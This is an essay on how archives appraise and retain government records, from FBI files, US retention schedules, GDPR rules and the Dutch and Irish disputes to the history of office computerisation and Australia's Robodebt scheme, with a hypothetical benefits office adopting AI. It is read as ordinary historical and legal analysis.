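Terry Cook, of the National Archives of Canada, developed macro-appraisal from about 1990. Archivists using it first study what an institution does, which of its functions affect citizens most and which offices carry them out. They then look at the files, mainly to check that the chosen offices hold good records. Because Cook was interested in how citizens and the state interact, the method can favour a benefits office's case files over a minister's speeches.

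But archivists who rank an institution's functions before reading its files may trust a misleading official account of what it does. The FBI, for example, committed burglaries that no official description of its functions would have mentioned. Cook did expect archivists to check the files afterwards, but archivists who are short of staff may be tempted to skip that step.

### Twenty-five million FBI files

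From 1945, the National Archives let the FBI destroy field office files after the Bureau assured it that headquarters had copies or summaries of their contents. Archivists examined a few files in 1945 and 1946, all chosen by the FBI. They examined no more until 1978 because FBI director J. Edgar Hoover had not let outsiders see them. In 1978, they compared 76 field files, again chosen by FBI staff, with the headquarters versions and again concluded that field files were not worth keeping.

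In June 1979 a group of historians, journalists and campaigning organisations sued in *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster*. Judge Harold Greene halted the destruction in January 1980 and ordered a new plan. Some archivists had testified that they could judge such records without seeing any of them, but Greene found it incredible that anyone could do this "wholly by remote control".

The National Archives and Records Service's *Appraisal of the Records of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1981) describes the work of a team of 17 that had to appraise about 25 million case files, which the FBI had sorted into 214 classifications, such as kidnapping or espionage. At headquarters, the team planned to examine about 3,000 files, or one in 2,000. They chose the first file in each classification at random and the rest at regular intervals. Small classifications would have yielded only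 one file, so the team set minimum numbers.

| Files in the classification | Minimum sample |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 40 | 5 |
| 40 to 300 | 10 |
| 300 to 750 | 15 |
| 750 to 1,500 | 20 |
| 1,500 or more | 35 |

These minimums roughly doubled the headquarters sample. Like trapping mice on several nights, they reduce the chance of missing something that is there. If a tenth of the files in a large classification are valuable, a random sample of 5 will miss all of them 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), while a sample of 35 will do so only 2.5 per cent of the time (0.9³⁵).

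But if only one file in 1,000 is valuable, a sample of 35 files will include no valuable ones 97 per cent of the time. The team therefore asked scholars to suggest important cases and compiled a list of about 4,000 to keep regardless of what the sample showed. A National Archives schedule for later FBI records adds simple tests for identifying such cases, including whether the file has five or more newspaper clippings.

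The team examined nearly 18,000 files, including files from seven field offices. Only 26.5 per cent of the sample had any research potential, but the share in the whole collection may differ because minimum sample sizes gave small classifications extra weight. A file's thickness was the best single predictor of research potential.

Files from the FBI office in charge of a case had as much research potential as headquarters files, contrary to the old assumption about field offices. More than half of the records the team chose to keep came from the field. The plan kept about 50,000 of the FBI's 300,000 cubic feet of records, or one sixth, far above the usual share for federal records.

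Two thirds of the sampled FBI files were less than a quarter of an inch thick, so keeping only thick and famous files would have given later researchers a poor picture of the bureau's ordinary work. For some classifications, the plan therefore also kept a systematic sample of 1,500 to 5,000 files. A baseline has to show what was normal, so it depends on routine files like these.

Few agencies could expect their records to be appraised as thoroughly as the FBI's. In *The FBI Records Appraisal*, Bradsher (1988) calls that appraisal the most extensive and expensive that federal archivists had ever carried out. Judge Greene did not accept the final records schedule until September 1986.

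The archivists also had to appraise their own papers from the project. According to the National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, they kept the minutes of their meetings and a database of the files they had examined. They marked the original data sheets for destruction, although 40 per cent had reviewers' comments that nobody had entered in the database. Historians can therefore look up the team's rating of a file but may not find the reasons for it.

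### What would be left in 2056?

Suppose the benefits office is a US federal agency that begins using AI in 2026. The table shows what the current general schedules imply for records of how its staff worked before the change.

| Record | Schedule and item | How long the agency must keep it | Left in 2056? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official position description | GRS 2.1, item 020 | 2 years after the job ends or its description changes | Only if the job hardly changes |
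| Official organisation charts and procedure manuals for the agency's main work | Excluded from GRS 5.1, item 010 | Set by the agency's own schedule | Depends on the agency |
| Delegations of authority for the main work | The agency's own schedule | Set by that schedule | Depends on the agency |
| Routine benefit case files | The agency's own schedule | Set by that schedule | Probably a sample at most |
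| Office-level administrative procedures and workload reports | GRS 5.1, item 010 | Until the office no longer needs them | Probably not |
| Ordinary system access logs | GRS 3.2, item 030 | Until the office no longer needs them | Probably not |
| Access logs for highly sensitive systems | GRS 3.2, item 031 | 6 years after a password change or account closure | Unlikely |
| Cybersecurity event logs | GRS 3.2, item 036 | 30 months | Unlikely |

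Agencies may keep most of these records longer, but only if they need them for their work. The rule for position descriptions is especially unhelpful for anyone who wants a baseline. If an agency rewrites a job description because an AI system now drafts the decisions, the two-year retention period for the old description begins. The National Archives' *FAQs for GRS 2.1, Employee Acquisition Records* explains that the personnel department holds the official copy. Other copies may last longer, such as those in employees' personnel files, but a researcher would have to search for them person by person.

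Workload reports could show how much the number of files per official rose. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.1* classifies these reports as office administrative records, along with minutes of meetings about administration, but requires each agency to make its own rule for official organisation charts. The National Archives decided to keep its own charts permanently, but other agencies may choose differently.

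Access logs could show whether an official had a file open for two hours or twelve seconds before approving it. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023) treats them as security records, useful mainly for catching intruders and misuse. Each agency decides which of its systems are sensitive enough for the six-year retention rule. According to *GRS Status Updates* (2026), the Archives was redrafting the item on cybersecurity logs in June 2026 because the White House budget office had replaced the memo it was based on. The Archives' 2026 guidance on AI materials is separate from these items.

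### Whose e-mail lasts?

Officials now discuss many decisions by e-mail, and many US agencies decide which messages to keep based on who holds the account. Under this approach, called Capstone, an agency lists its senior posts and permanently keeps the mail of whoever holds them, apart from junk and personal messages. Agencies delete other employees' mail after seven years, or after three if the employees do routine or support work. Capstone's advantage is that it doesn't rely on every employee to file each message by hand, which busy people tend not to do.

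The National Archives' *GRS 6.1, Email and Other Electronic Messages Managed Under a Capstone Approach* (2026), a draft revision, puts the number of posts whose email is kept permanently at more than 19,500. It justifies deleting the rest on the grounds that junior staff's email does not usually involve policy or critical decisions. That is true of most individual messages, but in the benefits office the change is visible only across many routine ones. If an official writes to a colleague that the system's draft refusals are always right and no longer worth checking, that message could be deleted in three years, while the director's announcement of the new system would be kept.

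The draft would also let agencies remove some assistants and programme heads from the permanent list if their superiors' mail "substantially" captures their own. The Archives expects this and other changes to cut the list by about 10 per cent. The FBI similarly assumed that anything important in its field offices had already reached headquarters. Steinwall reports that JoAnne Yates criticised this "tip-of-the-iceberg" approach in 1985.

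Agencies can still mark individual messages from junior staff as permanent, but somebody has to notice that they matter. The draft schedule doesn't cover messages on collaboration platforms or in video meetings, so agencies need other rules for those.

### The Windrush landing cards

Between 1948 and the early 1970s, many people moved to Britain from the Caribbean and other parts of the Commonwealth. They became known as the Windrush generation, after a ship that brought some of the first. The Immigration Act 1971 let those who had already settled stay indefinitely, but the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave them no document to prove it. When the government tightened immigration checks in the 2010s, some long-settled residents lost jobs, homes or medical care because they lacked papers. Officials wrongly detained or deported others.

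In April 2018 *The Guardian* reported that the Home Office had destroyed thousands of landing cards, which recorded when people had arrived. The border agency had stored them in a basement in Croydon and disposed of them in 2010 when it moved out. A former employee told the newspaper that staff had used the cards to check arrival dates.

The Home Office replied that the cards could not prove that someone had gone on living in Britain, and that it had destroyed them to comply with data protection law. The first point is correct, but a card could still have supplied evidence that a person's case lacked. Some people could use passenger lists instead, which the National Archives in London has for many ships that arrived up to 1960. Those lists do not help people who came later or by air.

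Politicians argued about which party was responsible, because the agency had approved a plan to clear old paper records in 2009, under a Labour government, and carried it out under a Conservative-led one. Officials had treated evidence of people's rights as unneeded paper to clear out before they left a building.

A random sample of the cards would have been enough for a historian studying migration, but useless to anyone whose card was not in it. The FBI team had faced this problem and asked government lawyers which files might affect somebody's legal rights. The lawyers' list included files on people agents had arrested, wiretapped or collected damaging information about.

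### The datasets withdrawn in 2025

Governments can also withdraw records they have already published. On 31 January 2025, US health agencies took down web pages and datasets to comply with President Trump's order on what it called gender ideology. The removed material included results from a national survey that had asked high-school students about their health since 1991. Within days, *The New York Times* counted more than 8,000 pages missing from government websites. A doctors' group sued, and on 11 February Judge John D. Bates ordered the health agencies to restore pages that the group's members relied on.

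Volunteers and librarians had begun copying federal data before the removals. On 6 February, Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab released copies of more than 311,000 datasets listed on Data.gov, the government's data catalogue. The copies filled about 16 terabytes and included metadata and digital signatures that let users check where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. Other groups formed the Data Rescue Project to coordinate their work. When the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew EJScreen, a tool for mapping pollution alongside income and race, outside researchers put a working copy online.

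Taking a file off a website does not necessarily destroy it, because the agency may still hold the original and must follow its retention schedule, but the public can no longer check it. Volunteers saved many past results, though they cannot run future surveys. They could copy only what was public, and agencies rarely publish the staffing tables, procedure manuals and access logs that would show how their officials made decisions.

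### Should offices keep everything?

The best argument for keeping every record is that nobody can predict which ones will matter, and destruction can't be undone. Digital storage has also weakened the old objection that records take up too much space. By 1975, for example, the FBI's headquarters files filled 7,000 cabinets and were growing by about a cabinet a day. In 2024, the National Archives added 463 terabytes of electronic records to its permanent collection, according to Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren’t built to last*.

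Files cost money to store and to convert to new formats, and a careless conversion can change a document's apparent meaning. AI is making searches easier by finding relevant documents that a keyword search would miss. Releasing those documents is harder because an official's inbox may contain medical bills and family messages, and agencies must remove private or secret material before they disclose anything. Jason Baron, a former director of litigation at the National Archives, told Scientific American that some people wait more than a decade for a complete response to a request.

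Old records also create legal risk. Agencies must destroy files on job vacancies after two years, and the National Archives warns that keeping them longer may expose an agency to liability. This argument deserves some suspicion, because a rejected applicant may need those files to win a lawsuit against the agency.

People may also write less down if they know every word will last. Judge Greene found that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, had made the FBI's record-keepers more inclined to destroy files. Officials can now use self-deleting messages. Even a strict law depends on officials complying with it. In 2026 the Justice Department argued that the Presidential Records Act, which makes a president's official records public property, was unconstitutional, and in May Judge Bates ordered White House staff to obey it.

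An office doesn't need to keep every file to measure ordinary practice. A random sample of 1,500 of the benefits office's 31,200 yearly files would show how often officials changed a draft decision, to within about 2.5 percentage points (0.98 ÷ √1,500 ≈ 0.025). But an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal still needs their own file. The objections about volume and private material apply mostly to case files and e-mail, and are weak reasons to discard a staffing table or a procedure manual.

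## Does privacy law require the evidence to be deleted?

A log showing that an official spent twelve seconds on a benefit claim contains personal data about both the official and the applicant. It describes how the official worked, and it concerns the applicant's income and perhaps their health. In the European Union (EU), both people have rights over this data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

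Two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR favour deletion. Data minimisation limits an organisation to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Storage limitation forbids it to keep data "in a form which permits identification" for longer than that purpose requires. Once the time for appeals and audits has passed, a benefits office will have no more reason to keep a file. It can then delete the file, or remove everything that identifies people and keep the rest.

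Article 5 also lets an organisation keep personal data for longer if it uses them only for archiving in the public interest, for scientific or historical research, or for statistics. People can normally demand that an organisation erase their data, but Article 17(3)(d) removes that right where erasure would make one of these purposes impossible or seriously harm it. Article 89 requires safeguards for these uses. The organisation must use no more personal data than it needs, and must use data that identify nobody if such data would serve the purpose.

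### Who counts as an archive?

The GDPR's introductory notes describe public-interest archives as bodies with a legal duty to acquire and preserve records of lasting value and give people access to them. Unlike a national archive, a bank or retailer usually has no such duty. A private employer may keep records for its own purposes, such as defending a lawsuit, but it can't keep them indefinitely just in case a historian wants them later.

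The rule can be narrow for private bodies, as it is for Dutch schools. In written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, 2026), the Dutch government explained that its Archives Act covers all the records of a school run by a public body. If a private foundation runs the school, as is usual, the Act covers only records of how it uses its public powers, such as awarding diplomas. An insurer that uses AI to assess claims would rarely have such powers.

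Private employers have two other ways to preserve their records. They can take part in a research or statistical project, provided it is a real project with safeguards, or they can give the records to a public archive that is willing to take them. The Dutch Act covers private records that a public repository has taken in.

### Changes proposed in 2025

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Article 5 currently treats later use for archiving, research or statistics as not incompatible with the purpose for which an organisation collected the data. Under the new wording, reproduced by Compliance & Risks, such use would count as compatible regardless of the test in Article 6(4). That test covers how the old and new purposes are related, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the people concerned.

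An office could then pass old review logs to an archive without applying the test. The gain would be small, because the existing wording already supports the same result. The change also would not give a private employer the status of an archive.

The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the amendment, combined with a broader definition of scientific research, could let companies develop commercial AI under rules meant for public-interest research. The member states' governments partly address this objection in a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). Under the draft, research should be independent and add to general knowledge, although companies may profit from the results. The draft also states that archiving must still comply with Article 89.

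The Commission also wanted the law to say that data are not necessarily personal just because someone could identify the people in them. Under that change, the GDPR might not have applied to a university studying coded review logs without the key to the names. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states rejected the change and kept the existing definition when they agreed their position in October 2026. Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so negotiations could not begin and the existing GDPR still applied.

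### 485,000 files on suspected collaborators

After the Second World War, the Dutch authorities investigated hundreds of thousands of people for collaborating with the German occupiers. The National Archives in The Hague holds about 485,000 of their files, which include witness statements, verdicts, party membership cards and private letters. A 75-year restriction on access expired at the start of 2025. The archive planned to begin putting the files online on 2 January and to let anyone search them for any word or name.

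Five weeks earlier, the Dutch data protection regulator had issued a formal warning. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in *Formele waarschuwing CABR* (2024), accepted that the files were historically important and did not oppose opening them as such. Its objection to the method had three steps:

1. The Archives Act obliges the archive to let people consult open records, which gives it a legal basis for sharing personal data, but only as far as that is necessary.
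2. Publishing the files online was probably not necessary, because people could search them in the archive's reading room. If the Act did require online publication, the archive would be failing in its duty with most of its other collections.
3. Data on matters such as political beliefs and criminal offences need a specific exception in national law. The Act let the archive store and manage such data, but not make them available to readers.

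The archive planned to publish only the files of suspects known to be dead, whom the GDPR does not protect because it covers only living people. But the files also name victims, witnesses and suspects' children, some of whom are still alive. The archive offered to remove their details on request, but the regulator did not think this would make the publication lawful. The archive's own lawyers had already advised in a memo (Nationaal Archief, 2023) that files with sensitive data on people who might be alive should not, in principle, go online.

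The education minister called off the online opening in December 2024. Relatives and researchers can now search the digitised files at the National Archives, regional archives and a war research institute. A researcher who studies the persecution of Jews in The Hague complained on the government's consultation website, internetconsultatie.nl, that victims' families could still find hardly any information. Stichting Werkgroep Herkenning, which represents descendants of alleged collaborators, quoted someone who feared trouble at work if their grandparents' past came out.

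The government has proposed a law that would let the minister put such archives online after consulting the regulator and the public. It covers only archives about war, genocide, crimes against humanity and similar events, so it would not help anyone publish a benefits office's files. The lower house was due to vote on 22 September 2026. Charles Jeurgens, a professor of archival science, says in Hell's *Amendment to the Archives Act does not make government archives immune to privacy legislation* (2026) that files on living suspects would stay offline even if the law passed.

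During the dispute, the regulator never asked the archive to destroy the files. The GDPR only limited who could read them and how.

### The recordings that Ireland wiped

In Ireland, a promise of confidentiality did lead to deletion. The Mother and Baby Homes Commission investigated institutions where unmarried women had given birth, often before losing their children to adoption. About 550 people spoke to its confidential committee. The commission recorded most of these conversations, used the recordings to write its report and then wiped them.

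After the report appeared in January 2021, the commission said that witnesses had agreed to be recorded on the understanding that it would destroy the audio. Some survivors replied that nobody had told them this. Others found that the report misrepresented what they had said, and without the recordings they could not prove it.

Ireland's data protection regulator asked the commission for its legal basis for deleting the recordings, because under the GDPR erasing data is a form of processing and all processing needs a lawful basis. The commission also had a statutory duty to hand its evidence to a minister before it dissolved, so it should have kept the recordings. It recovered them from backup tapes in February 2021.

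Witnesses who had spoken on a promise of secrecy had a fair claim to it. The commission could have asked each of them whether to delete their recording, close it for their lifetime or give them a copy. By deleting everything, it also took that choice away from witnesses who wanted their recordings kept.

### Seventy-two years

The United States keeps its census returns closed for 72 years. The Census Bureau and the National Archives agreed on this period in 1952, and Congress wrote it into law in 1978. The returns for 1950 opened in April 2022, and those for 1960 will open in 2032. While a census is closed, the public gets statistics, but people can request their own records and approved researchers can use some confidential data under supervision.

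Some people are still alive when the closure ends and their returns open. A child who was ten in 1950 was 82 when that year's returns opened. Closure also depends on future governments keeping the promise. In 1942 Congress lifted the confidentiality of census data for the war effort, and in 2007 the researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson reported that the Census Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Deletion can prevent that kind of misuse in a way that no closure rule can.

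### The case against keeping review logs

Officials have good reasons to dislike a log of how long they spend on each file. A manager could use it to rank them or to discipline anyone who is slow, including those who are slow because they check properly. Officials may then leave files open on the screen while they do something else. The log would still show twelve minutes per file, but that time would no longer be a good proxy for attention.

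Managers at a service centre in Nuremberg run by the clothing company H&M kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, and used them in decisions about their jobs. The practice was discovered in 2019, when a configuration error made the notes visible to the whole company for several hours. Hamburg's data protection authority fined H&M €35.3 million. Review times are much less personal than these notes, but the benefits office's log would also reveal who had applied for help and been refused.

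The same log can protect both applicants and officials. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people can generally refuse to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. An applicant who suspects that an official merely clicked "approve" has little evidence besides the log. Officials could use it to show that their workload made proper checking impossible. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) notes that Uber drivers have used GDPR requests for their own data to defend their rights as workers. It also reports a trade union institute's finding that the proposed amendments would weaken employees' data rights.

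Most of the danger to officials comes from managers who can look up a named person's times, which is a strong reason to restrict access to the log but a weaker reason to destroy it.

### What an average hides

The simplest restriction is to keep monthly averages and delete the rest. Suppose three officials in the imaginary benefits office approve 1,000 AI-drafted files in January and another 1,000 in December.

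| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed for 12 minutes | 1,000 | 0 |
| Files reviewed for 1 minute | 0 | 800 |
| Files reviewed for 56 minutes | 0 | 200 |
| Drafts that officials changed | 100 | 100, all in the 56-minute group |
| Average review time | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Override rate (share of drafts changed) | 10% | 10% |

The December average is (800 × 1 + 200 × 56) ÷ 1,000 = 12 minutes, the same as in January. Anyone who had only the last two rows would conclude that nothing had changed, although officials had stopped examining four fifths of the files. That change may have been sensible if those files were simple. To find out, a researcher would need to know which cases got one minute and whether the drafts were right.

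Counting the files in each time band would have revealed the change without naming anybody. But the office would have to choose the bands in advance, and nobody could later check whether the one-minute files came mostly from disabled applicants, for example. Averages don't always hide individuals. If three officials each handle the same number of files and together average 12 minutes per file, the two who averaged 10 and 11 can combine their figures and work out that their colleague averaged 15.

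Each way of protecting people removes different information.

| Option | How it protects people | Later analysis it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | The office deletes individual cases | Any comparison that nobody thought to count at the time |
| Pseudonyms | Codes replace names | Interviews and links to other records, once somebody destroys the key |
| Random sample | The office deletes most cases | Most individual complaints, and reliable study of rare errors |
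| Closure period | Nobody outside may read the records for decades | Any outside check before the period ends |
| Independent custodian | Managers can't search the records | Any study that the custodian refuses or can't afford to support |

Pseudonyms preserve the most detail, but they are weak protection in a small office, where a holiday rota may reveal who is behind each code. Each person's code also needs to stay the same from year to year. If the office issues new codes every January, nobody can tell whether officials who checked carefully in 2026 had become less careful by 2030, or whether hastier people had replaced them.

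A random sample limits the damage from a leak. If the office keeps 1,500 of its 31,200 yearly files, a thief gets about 5 per cent of them. But if a fault in the AI system wrongly refused ten people that year, the sample has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of them:

(1 − 1,500 ÷ 31,200)¹⁰ ≈ 0.61

A closure period preserves all the records but delays access to them. Under a 72-year rule, files from 2026 would open in 2098, far too late for anyone who wanted to reverse a change made in the 2020s. Supervised access for researchers, as at the Dutch archives, shortens the wait.

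An independent custodian, such as a public archive or a statistics office, addresses the officials' main worry because it can answer questions about their office as a whole without telling managers about individuals. But it is a tempting target for hackers if it holds many organisations' logs. The custodian needs to receive the records early and under written terms. In Ireland, the commission that made the recordings was their only keeper, and it wiped them before the minister could take charge.

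## What do archives show about the computerisation of government offices?

Government offices began moving clerical work to electronic computers in the 1950s, long enough ago that historians have already tried to establish who did what before that. They seldom have records of individual decisions, so they reconstruct how the offices worked from staff lists, letters between departments, equipment orders, union papers, photographs and interviews.

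Two histories of the British civil service use such papers differently. In *The Government Machine*, Agar (2003) links mechanisation to the rise of groups whose authority rested on their expertise. In *Compiling Inequalities*, the dissertation that preceded the book *Programmed Inequality*, Hicks (2009) objects that Agar pays too little attention to differences among the workers. Most of the people who ran the government's office machines were women in low grades, and Hicks asks what happened to them once computers made the work important.

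### Counting the staff

Comparing staff totals from before and after a computer arrived can miss its effects on jobs. Around 1960 Britain's Ministry of Pensions and National Insurance had two computers that affected staffing in opposite ways, but neither change would show in its total of just over 37,000 staff. A LEO II worked out the pay of 25,000 of the ministry's employees and replaced about 100 workers who had calculated overtime and other variations, largely by hand. An Emidec 2400 took on a new system of pension records, for which the ministry recruited close to 1,000 more clerical staff. Staff had to prepare a punched card for every contributor and pensioner, and they completed 5.5 million cards in the first year.

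Staff numbers were also falling before the computers came. In March 1952 the minister told Parliament that the national insurance office at Longbenton, Newcastle, had lost 129 staff since October and would lose about 250 more by the end of June, according to Hansard (1952), the official record of debates. Attributing the whole difference in staff numbers between 1951 and 1965 to computers would mean counting these earlier cuts as one of their effects.

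Official figures often mix different kinds of work. The Treasury planned to grow from 1,755 staff to 1,840 in 1968, and a minister said that most of the increase was in posts for computers, operational research, organisation and methods, and training (Hansard, 1968). The answer does not specify how many of the 85 extra posts were for computers. The 1961 census counted about 2.7 million women clerical workers, but Hicks estimates that it recorded up to 750,000 others, including some machine operators, under different headings.

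Reorganisations cause breaks in staff figures, much as moving a weather station does in weather records. In 1987 an MP asked how many women and men had worked in each Treasury grade since 1979. The minister replied that the information was "not available in the form requested" (Hansard, 1987). He offered figures for approximate grades instead, and warned that those from 1983 included some staff from another department. An older pamphlet, *Employment of Women in the Civil Service* (1929), is more helpful because it has a count of women by staff group on 1 April 1929 and a list of posts reserved for men or for women.

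Staff lists by grade show far more than totals do. Hicks found such lists for the Central Computing Bureau, which handled central government payroll and replaced an older punched-card office in 1965.

| Grade | Carried over from the old office | October 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Machine Operator | 16 | 31 |
| Machine Operator | 37 | 48 |
| Machine Assistant | 45 | 103 |
| Total | 98 | 182 |

More than two thirds of the growth was in the lowest grade. The lists come from papers on the bureau's "complement", the number of posts it was allowed, so fewer people may have worked at the machines. While these grades grew, the bureau was looking for 16 people from the higher executive grades to work as programmers, operators and systems analysts.

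### Letters that explain the numbers

The departments' letters and minutes can show what a staff list can't, which is why the bureau looked elsewhere for programmers when it already employed experienced operators. Notes of a confidential meeting in 1962 describe promotion out of the machine grades as "virtually theoretical", and some officials feared losing scarce talent if operators were promoted.

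In February 1969 a manager at the Norwich computing office complained that 17 Senior Machine Operators there were under 25 and on a pay scale that began at £814 a year. The manager accepted that they could do the work, but thought it out of proportion that "these girls, academically unqualified compared with clerical staff", should earn so much so soon. The office would therefore postpone non-essential appointments. Someone who saw only a staffing table could have mistaken the unfilled posts for a shortage of good candidates.

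Pay rules had the same effect on a larger scale. When the civil service brought in equal pay in the 1950s, it left out grades that employed only women, because there were no men in those grades to compare their pay with. According to Hicks's book, as quoted on the website *Women Computers & Typists*, the change did not help 54 per cent of women civil servants.

Equipment files are a useful check on the date a computer supposedly took over, because they can record faults where an inventory would show a working installation. In 1965 a Treasury official wrote that the department had replaced a "troublesome" computer with a second-hand one more than a year earlier, and that the replacement's performance was also unacceptable. The official's solution was to buy another from the same supplier at a discount.

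Reports by organisation-and-methods staff, who studied how offices worked and recommended changes, need similar care. *The Government Machine* follows the growth of this work at the Treasury. The Treasury's files include a report on a 1956 visit to the United States to study computers for clerical work, which is good evidence of what the experts hoped for. Later government studies forecast that computers would remove the need for more than 300,000 office jobs by 1975. Hicks concludes that the government did not get the promised savings on staff.

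Some of the most exact records were outside government. The papers of David Caminer, who worked on LEO computers, include a two-part specification for the Ministry of Pensions payroll. The Centre for Computing History's *74476 Specifications for Payroll Part I* lists programmes for amendments, pay statements and deductions, and its *74477 Specifications for Payroll Part II* covers grades, salary scales and equal pay. Together they set out the decisions that had to be made before the computer could run the payroll. The National Archives' *Records of Newcastle Central Office* describes the ministry's own surviving files as coming from branches that dealt with policy, finance and contributors' records.

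Photographs are weaker evidence of who did what. One in the History of Government blog's *A perfect nuisance* (2015) shows the staff of the Government Forms Department at Salford in about 1916 to 1918. A historian could count the staff but not tell who did which job, because they had left their desks to pose in rows. Computer makers' advertisements show people at machines, but Hicks finds that the advertisements made the work look glamorous and played down what it involved.

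Interviews fill some of the gaps in the archives. Two women who joined the Post Office's computer centre in 1965 told Hicks 40 years later that they had learned to read machine code, and operators sometimes corrected a program by editing the punched cards directly. The job title "operator" doesn't reflect these skills. But the two women disagreed about attitudes at the time. One asked, "What sixties were you in?" when the other recalled that people thought badly of women who worked at night alongside men.

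Neither the interviews nor the files show how the clerks whom the computers replaced used their judgement. The ministry's report gives the number of payroll workers, but not what they did when an overtime claim was unclear or how often they approved a doubtful one.

### German pensions after 1957

West Germany's pension insurers adopted computers unusually early. Kasper (2020), in *Wie der Sozialstaat digital wurde* ("How the welfare state became digital"), dates their first computer to 1956, when the insurer for salaried employees began using an IBM 650. A year later Konrad Adenauer's government changed the pension formula, and the insurers had to recalculate the pensions they were already paying. Kasper argues that they could not have done this in a reasonable time without computers.

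The new law and the new machines arrived almost together, so comparing the office in 1955 and 1960 can't separate their effects. The reform multiplied the work just as the computers were speeding it up. The number of staff could therefore stay stable even if what each person did changed greatly.

The date when computerisation began was also in doubt. The historian Winfried Süß had written that the same insurer installed its first computer of its own in 1970. Anyone who relied on that date would have included 14 years of computerised work in the pre-computer baseline.

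Kasper's best source for the insurers' decisions is the minutes of a joint committee on data processing, which representatives of the insurers and ministries attended. The committee first met in 1958, so its minutes do not cover the office before computers. Kasper also used ministry files, annual reports, trade journals and the archives of the manufacturer Siemens. For East Germany, the main records come from the trade union federation that ran social insurance and controlled its computing centre in Leipzig.

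Most of these papers record the views of managers, officials and suppliers. Kasper found no diaries, letters or memoirs by caseworkers or punched-card operators, and turned to union files and studies by social scientists from the 1980s. Those studies are valuable for understanding how screens arrived on officials' desks, but they came about 30 years too late to observe how a caseworker handled an incomplete employment history in 1955.

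### From caseworkers to designers

An official has discretion when the rules leave a choice. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argue that computers moved much of this discretion from the officials who handled cases to the legal staff, policy staff and software experts who designed the systems. Their main example is the Dutch student grants office.

| Period | What officials did with an application |
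|---|---|
| Before the mid-1960s | Judged each student's ability and need, with a superior's signature |
| Early 1980s | Accepted or rejected the computer's proposal |
| From 1986 | Typed in the form, after which the computer decided |
| From about 1996 | Increasingly nothing, as students and other agencies supplied the data electronically |

Before computerisation, officials did not always use their discretion well. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department refused a grant to a student who had arrived by car. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept it. An approval from 1983 could look much like one from 1963, as in the imaginary benefits office.

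Designers also made choices in interpreting the law, because a program needs an exact meaning for every vague term. In the student grants system, they chose one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which a court later rejected. An official who misread the rules would have affected only their own cases, but the designers' reading applied to every student it covered.

Dutch traffic fines changed in a similar way. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could consider the circumstances. Afterwards cameras recorded most offences and a computer sent out fixed fines. A driver could still appeal to a prosecutor, but a missing road sign no longer reduced the fine.

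In both Dutch cases, discretion also moved to parliament. The Student Finance Act of 1986 set out the assessment in detail, and the traffic law replaced individual judgement with standard penalties. The same is true of the German pension formula. Designers gained only the choices the law left open, which may have been far fewer than the caseworkers lost.

The British payroll is a poor test of the claim because its clerks mostly applied fixed pay rules, so they had less discretion to lose. But British managers behaved as if designing systems brought power. Hicks reports that they reserved programming for executive staff because they thought computing was too important to the running of government to leave to the machine grades.

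Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to large offices that decide thousands of cases under detailed rules, and leave open whether it holds for teaching, nursing or policing. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens later described the original finding as tentative. A literature review, *Digital discretion*, also concludes that the scope for caseworkers' judgement is shrinking, to an extent that depends on policymakers' choices and how professionalised the staff are. Evidence about the earlier period remains thin, and the incidents of the sewing and the car don't show how often officials departed from the usual amount.

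### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme has a much fuller record, because a public inquiry could demand documents and question the people who wrote them. The scheme looked for welfare overpayments made since the 2010–11 financial year. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures.

Before Robodebt, staff at the Department of Human Services investigated selected cases where the two sets of figures disagreed, and could ask employers for payslips before deciding whether somebody owed money. Under Robodebt, a computer took over the comparison and the recipient had to disprove the result. If the recipient supplied no other evidence, the system divided the year's income by 26 and treated the answer as the income for each fortnight.

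This works only if somebody earns the same amount all year. Suppose a woman has no work for 13 fortnights and claims a benefit, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 and claims nothing. Her yearly income is $26,000, so the system assumes that she earned $1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the false debt is:

13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $5,850

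She reported her income correctly and owes nothing. A payslip with dates on it would have shown this.

Removing the staff check allowed the scheme to grow quickly. According to news reports, by late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week querying people's income, compared with about 20,000 a year under the old process. Not every letter led to a debt, but 526,000 people eventually received debt notices, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each.

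The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which began work in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, traced the scheme back to the Department of Human Services. The legal magazine LSJ describes the early documents:

- **June 2014.** A minute in the department set out the main features of the scheme and did not identify the law as an obstacle.
- **October 2014.** The department told the separate Department of Social Services about the idea.
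- **November 2014.** Social Services received legal advice that averaging income in this way "did not accord with legislation".

The government nevertheless announced the scheme in the 2015 budget and began a pilot that year. By the end of 2016 it faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

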